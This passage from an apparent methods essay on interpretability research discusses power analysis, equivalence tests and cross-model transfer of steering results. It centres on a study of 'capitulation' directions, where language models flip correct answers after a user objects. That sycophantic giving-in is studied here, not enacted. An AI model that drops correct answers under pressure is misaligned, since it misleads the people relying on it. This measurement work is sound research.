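The 95% interval for the difference runs from −8.0 to +2.6, so the data are compatible with the rejected direction having the larger effect. The same calculation for the strong and marginal directions gives a difference of −6.2 points (z of about −2.5), which is significant even after correction for two comparisons.

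This treats the estimates as independent, although the models answered questions from the same pool. Positive correlation between the estimates would reduce the standard error, but the correlation would have to reach about 0.75 for the first difference to be significant. That seems unlikely for two models with different errors.

The negative control is therefore inconclusive. Its interval includes a 4.8-point reduction, the size of the effect in Qwen2.5-7B, and its estimate has the same sign. The evidence for no effect is stronger in Llama-3.1-8B, where the interval excludes a reduction of that size. However, 13% of that model's answers were repetition loops, both with and without the edit, so the test may not reflect how the model normally behaves.

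The claim about probe quality is weaker still. From lowest to highest AUROC, the changes are −2.1, +1.4 and −4.8, which is not a steady trend. Even if probe quality were unrelated to the effect of removal, the best of three probes would have the largest effect one time in three. The three directions also come from models of different sizes and families, so something else about Qwen2.5-7B might explain its result.

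The plan required a fourth test, on Qwen2.5-14B, because its direction had passed the gate. Aamir and Bin Adil skipped this test because of a spending limit that was also in the plan. They disclose this and predict that the test would have shown no effect. A more informative experiment would remove several directions with different AUROCs from the same model, using the same questions, so that model size and family could not explain differences in the results.

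### Power and equivalence tests

The standard errors above also show what the negative control could have detected. Suppose the rejected direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B really reduced flips by 4.8 points. With a standard error of 2.04, the chance of a significant result at the 5% level would have been

Φ(4.8/2.04 − 1.96) ≈ Φ(0.39) ≈ 0.65

so the test would have missed the effect about a third of the time. For an effect half as large, its power was only about 22%.

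Showing that an effect is negligible requires an equivalence test, like those for generic drugs described earlier. A non-significant result would not be enough, even with more power. The researcher first chooses a margin Δ, the smallest effect that matters, and concludes that the true effect is negligible only if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ. The interval is 90% because the equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

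With Δ = 4.8 points, the null result for Qwen2.5-1.5B fails the test because its 90% interval (−5.5 to +1.3) extends below −4.8. The null result for Llama-3.1-8B passes, with an interval of −1.5 to +4.3. With Δ = 2.4 points, both fail, although the Llama interval does rule out a reduction of that size. Aamir and Bin Adil did not set a margin in advance, so these tests are post hoc and only illustrate the method.

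The next table gives estimates of how many questions a new test on Qwen2.5-1.5B would need, assuming its results vary as much from question to question as before. The equivalence figures also assume that the true effect is zero.

| Aim, with 80% power | Questions |
|---|---|
| Detect a change of 4.8 points | 138 |
| Detect a change of 2.4 points | about 550 |
| Show that the effect is within ±4.8 points | about 150 |
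| Show that the effect is within ±2.4 points | about 600 |

Comparing two directions takes more questions. To detect a true difference of 2.7 points between the strong and the rejected direction, the researchers would need about eight times as many, roughly 1,200 for one model and 780 for the other, but their whole pool had 568.

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) comes close to an equivalence test. Quirke added a direction for "plus" or "minus" to prompts that asked for the opposite operation inside a longer calculation. The model gave the answer that the added operation would produce in 0 of 32 trials each way. The upper limit of the 95% interval is 10.9%, because a true rate that high would produce no successes in 32 trials only about 2.5% of the time (0.891³² ≈ 2.5%). This is below the 30% that Quirke had set in advance as the effect to rule out,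 so the null result excludes a large effect. However, in one direction of one task the edit barely changed the output, which makes that half of the result much less convincing.

### What a second sample from the same source leaves open

Testing a direction on new questions from the same pool corrects for chance in how the direction was selected, but not for flaws that both samples share. In Aamir and Bin Adil's data, each question received only one objection of each type, so the flip and the hold in each of the 1,499 matched pairs followed different types of objection. The direction might therefore partly encode the wording of the objection instead of the model's tendency to give in.

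There is some evidence that the wording of the objections explains part of the result. Attention heads in the first layer have done little processing of the text, yet 57% of them in Qwen2.5-7B beat their own shuffled-label thresholds for predicting flips, compared with 25% in the middle layers. Aamir and Bin Adil computed a separate direction for each type of objection. These directions all pointed partly the same way, so wording is probably not the whole explanation, but some of the cosines between them were as low as 0.10 in Qwen2.5-7B. Adding more questions with the same design would reproduce the problem. Giving each question several wordings of the same type of objection would let researchers compare flips and holds within a type.

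The judge is another shared source of error. It agreed with one of the researchers on 81% of 200 conversations from two small models, and it marked correct answers as incorrect more often than the reverse. Having independent people score a second sample could reveal errors that the same judge would repeat.

Repeatedly splitting one dataset does not provide independent validation either. *Comparing survival prediction models with sharp bounds on Brier-risk differences* (2026), a statistics paper about medical predictions, repeats its analysis on 100 random splits for each application. In one application, 30 splits favoured the new model. The paper treats such figures as a measure of sensitivity to the split, not as independent validation. The two-split test by Sadeghi and Becker has the same limit because both splits come from one source.

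### Transfer to other prompts and models

A stricter confirmation test changes something that should not matter if the claim is true. Quirke applied this idea to attention heads in three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. He distinguishes four findings: removing a head harms performance on a task, a probe can read task information from the head, restoring the head's output in the same prompt repairs the harm, and copying its output to another prompt transfers the computation.

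One head in Qwen2.5-7B had the first three properties for adding and subtracting clock times. It belonged to a set of five whose removal lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other tasks. Restoring this head's output at the prompt tokens repaired 82% of the damage caused by removal. Quirke then copied the head's output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209. As a control, Quirke copied the output from another subtraction prompt instead, and this raised it by 1.338. The head therefore seems to carry something general about the prompt. Without the control, Quirke might have reported that it carries addition.

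None of the heads that Quirke tested this way transferred a computation cleanly. But the full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and its positive controls were limited. A direction already known to work raised the success rate from 27% to 80% on prompts that left the task open, but had no effect on prompts that explicitly asked for something else. Quirke therefore does not claim that transferable states are absent.

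Results can differ just as much between models. Agarwal and colleagues applied the same procedure to five models and two tasks. In all five models, the last quarter of the layers usually determined which sign the model wrote. Subtracting a "sign direction" corrected between 4% and 93% of the held-out errors, depending on the model and task. The highest figure is 13 out of 14 errors in Llama-3.3-70B, so the true rate could be as low as 66%. The edit almost never worked in Phi-4, apparently because about 15 layers all push towards the same sign. A test on Llama alone would have suggested that finding the layers that determine a model's output is enough to change that output.

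*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman et al., 2025) tested three published steering methods on many more models than the original studies had used. Two of the methods, function vectors and task vectors, extract a vector from prompts with worked examples and insert it into prompts without any, as a substitute for the examples. The paper tested these two on up to 36 models from 14 families, using 11 tasks such as translating words and naming capitals. The table shows how often each method reached a given share of the model's accuracy with five examples.

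| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | At least 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The figures for the best settings are probably too high. For function vectors, Da Silva and colleagues tried every layer, eight strengths and eight different numbers of attention heads, and kept the highest score on 50 test words per task. Even so, the method fell short of 90% in almost half the combinations.

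The third method, DoLa, tries to make answers more factual by comparing the predictions of early and late layers. Its original study reported results only for the first Llama models. Da Silva and colleagues tested it on ten models. Accuracy on the main TruthfulQA measure rose in two (the original Llama and Pythia), stayed the same in five and fell in three. They could not identify what makes a model suitable for these methods, so a researcher who wants to use one on a new model has to test it on that model.

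### Labels for the strength of a claim

A report can show how far each direction got by giving it a label with a fixed meaning. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, use three. They studied a network trained on data from IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice, and searched 1,024 sparse-autoencoder features for physical concepts:

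- A candidate is a feature whose activation is associated with a concept in the discovery data.
- A validated feature still predicts the concept on separate data, including when the researchers compare events that are similar in brightness and other confounding properties.
- A causal feature is a validated one whose removal or replacement changes a particular output by more than a preset minimum and by more than matched controls do.

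One study used separate datasets for training an autoencoder, checking its accuracy, finding candidate features, validating them and testing their effects. A feature for bright events with little noise had an AUROC of 0.91 on the validation data, and 0.79 among matched events. The study trained the autoencoder four times, and a similar feature appeared each time, though it met every validation criterion in only three of the four.

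Whether a feature counts as causal depends on which output is measured. Removing this feature changed the error in the predicted direction of the neutrino by 0.03 degrees, which was about as much as removing unrelated features and below the preset minimum of 0.05. But when the researchers trained a second output to estimate the size of that error, removing the feature raised the estimate by about a third. Similarly, a direction in a language model could affect whether the model refuses a request but not how it words the refusal.

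Researchers can miss a feature's effect if they treat the scheme's labels as steps and test only validated features. One feature in the study failed validation because it did not reliably indicate brightness in individual events. When the researchers removed it anyway to test its effect, the error in the neutrino's direction rose by 15 degrees on bright events and 11 on dim ones. A veto can likewise discard a direction whose removal has a strong effect.

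It is safer to report what a direction predicts separately from what removing it does. For the three capitulation directions, that would give:

| Direction | As a predictor of flips | When removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Passed the gate, but may partly encode the type of objection | Fewer flips on held-out questions |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Barely passed, with the same possible confound | No reduction as large as 2.4 points |
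| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Better than shuffled labels, but failed the gate | Inconclusive |
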